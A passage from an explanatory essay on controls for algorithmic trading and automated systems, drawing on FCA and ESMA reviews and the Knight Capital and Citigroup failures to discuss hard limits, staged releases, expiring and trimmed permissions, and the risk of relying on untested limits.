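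The firms' limits were therefore better than their staff's understanding of them. Limits can protect a firm from people who don't understand them, but those people are less likely to notice when a limit is missing. The FCA based its findings on documents, data and meetings, and does not report sending test orders through the controls, so its word "adequate" is weaker evidence than a successful test would be. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances of improvement.

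Most of the ten firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. The best entries described each algorithm's purpose, who owned it, who could operate it, where it traded and which limits applied. Such an inventory helps a new employee begin to understand the algorithms' authority. It fails when the entries are wrong, as Citigroup's were, or when they describe only intended behaviour, which doesn't include authority that nobody has recognised.

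In 2024, ESMA found that most EU firms had built order controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. Under its non-binding guidance, a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not be able to get around a hard block by slicing the order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that overriding a warning require an active step, such as entering the order again, whereas Citigroup's trader had dismissed 711 warnings with one click.

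The guidance also covers the error in the share-trading example. ESMA expects a firm to check the size of each small order, and also to check the original order and the running total of the small orders sent to fill it, in case the algorithm gets into a loop. Both the supervisor's program and Power Peg would fail this check.

Firms have to retest an algorithm after a "material" change, but a series of minor adjustments can add up to one without anyone testing the result. For example, twenty successive increases of 3 per cent raise a limit by 81 per cent. A firm can guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with the previous version.

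### Staged release and the removal of old code

In a staged release, a firm installs new software on a few machines or gives it a small share of the work, then expands its use only if nothing goes wrong. Some firms in the FCA review sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely. A pilot limits the damage from a fault, but it may be too small to reveal one. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, a pilot of 200 orders has an 18 per cent chance of encountering it. The firm would need about 3,000 orders for a 95 per cent chance.

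Knight also released its code in stages, but this did not protect it because nobody compared the servers. A program can do this by calculating a fingerprint of the software on each server, a short string that changes if the software does, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The program keeps the new function switched off until every server matches. Knight's eighth server would have failed this check. The servers must be compared with the approved version and not just with each other, because all eight could be running the same wrong version. The check must also cover the settings, and it will miss any server that is not on its list.

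Deleting unused code is the most complete remedy for a *dormant function*. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the reused flag would have had no old code to activate. But deletion can create a new gap. Latour's faulty orders began when an engineer removed code that another team needed. It is safer to disable the old code reversibly first, watch for complaints through at least one full business cycle, and then delete it.

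### Permissions that expire or shrink

An expiring permission ends on a set date unless someone renews it, which limits how long a forgotten permission can last. Suppose an organisation forgets to withdraw 20 temporary permissions a year. After five years, it has 100 forgotten permissions. If each one instead expires within 90 days of the work ending, it has about five at any time. The measure fails if managers renew every permission without reviewing it, and it can also cut someone off in the middle of urgent work.

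Automatic trimming removes permissions that nobody has used for a set period. The length of that period determines how much legitimate work the trimming blocks. In a hypothetical example, a department holds 1,000 permissions but needs only 100, including 20 that it uses once a year, on dates spread evenly over the year.

| Time without use before removal | Unneeded permissions removed | Needed permissions wrongly removed |
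|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 900 | About 15 |
| 13 months | 900 | None |

The shorter period removes excess authority ten months sooner but causes about 15 refusals when people come to do their yearly tasks. If administrators respond by granting too much, some excess authority returns, so a trimming tool should record what it removed and offer to restore exactly that permission. A solver like the one Amazon uses can also list in advance which requests a trimmed policy would newly refuse.

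Trimming permissions also suits AI agents, because an agent's past use of a permission is a poor guide to its future use. Once the permission is removed, the agent cannot use it, regardless of what it reads.

### Knowing the limits without knowing the workings

Nobody can learn everything a complex system can do. Even the simple program in the share-trading example could send its 500 daily orders, each for between 1 and 1,000 shares, in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences. No training course or disclosure law could close the gap if that meant knowing them all. According to one recital to RTS 6, self-assessment should give a firm "a full understanding" of its trading systems, but this is hard to take literally.

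The usual reply is that operators need to know a system's limits and can leave its workings to specialists. If the program has a hard limit of 50,000 shares a day, a supervisor who knows the limit also knows that the total will stay within it in every one of those sequences. Pilots rely on digital engine controllers in much the same way. Cutting authority can therefore also improve understanding, since a simple limit is easier to learn than the behaviour it constrains.

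Limits on what a system can do work best when the possible harm can be measured, such as in money, shares or degrees of movement. They work less well for an agent with access to a mailbox. An agent limited to one e-mail a day could still send the payroll to a stranger, so the owner also needs to limit what it can read and to whom it can write. Operators can also know a system's limits without knowing what it will fail to do. A driver may know her car's top speed and still be wrong about whether it brakes for pedestrians. And when a limit allows something dangerous, as the original limit on MCAS did, operators need to know enough about how the system works to recognise the danger when it occurs. Operators can therefore rely on knowing the limits alone only if someone who understands how the system works has chosen them well.

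### When people rely on a limit that does not work

A new limit also changes what people believe the system will do. Once the supervisor knows the program should stop at 50,000 shares, she has less reason to watch the total. But if the counter returns to zero whenever the program restarts, four restarts in a day would allow up to 250,000 shares, and she would be relying on a daily limit that the program doesn't have. Latour relied on its "failsafe" in this way. Citigroup's staff switched off a check in one system because they believed another system performed it.

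A limit can even make harm more likely if it is unreliable enough. Suppose the supervisor would notice a runaway program 60 per cent of the time without a limit, but only 10 per cent of the time once she trusts one. Without the limit, 40 per cent of runaways cause harm. With it, harm requires both that the limit fails, with probability f, and that she misses the problem:

P(harm) = f × 0.9

If the limit fails 5 per cent of the time, the result is 4.5 per cent, a large improvement. If it fails half the time, the result is 45 per cent, slightly worse than having no limit. In this invented case, the break-even failure rate is about 44 per cent. Most limits are surely more reliable than that, but a firm that has never tested its limit does not know its failure rate.

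The redesigned MCAS avoids part of this problem because its limits don't depend on what pilots believe. ESMA expects firms to test each trading control before use, after any major change to an algorithm that contains it, and after any event that suggests it may not be working. It also expects them to count how often each control has blocked an order. A count of zero could mean that no order has reached the limit or that somebody has switched the control off. To find out which, the firm can send an oversized order through the control in a test environment that matches the live settings and see whether the control blocks it.
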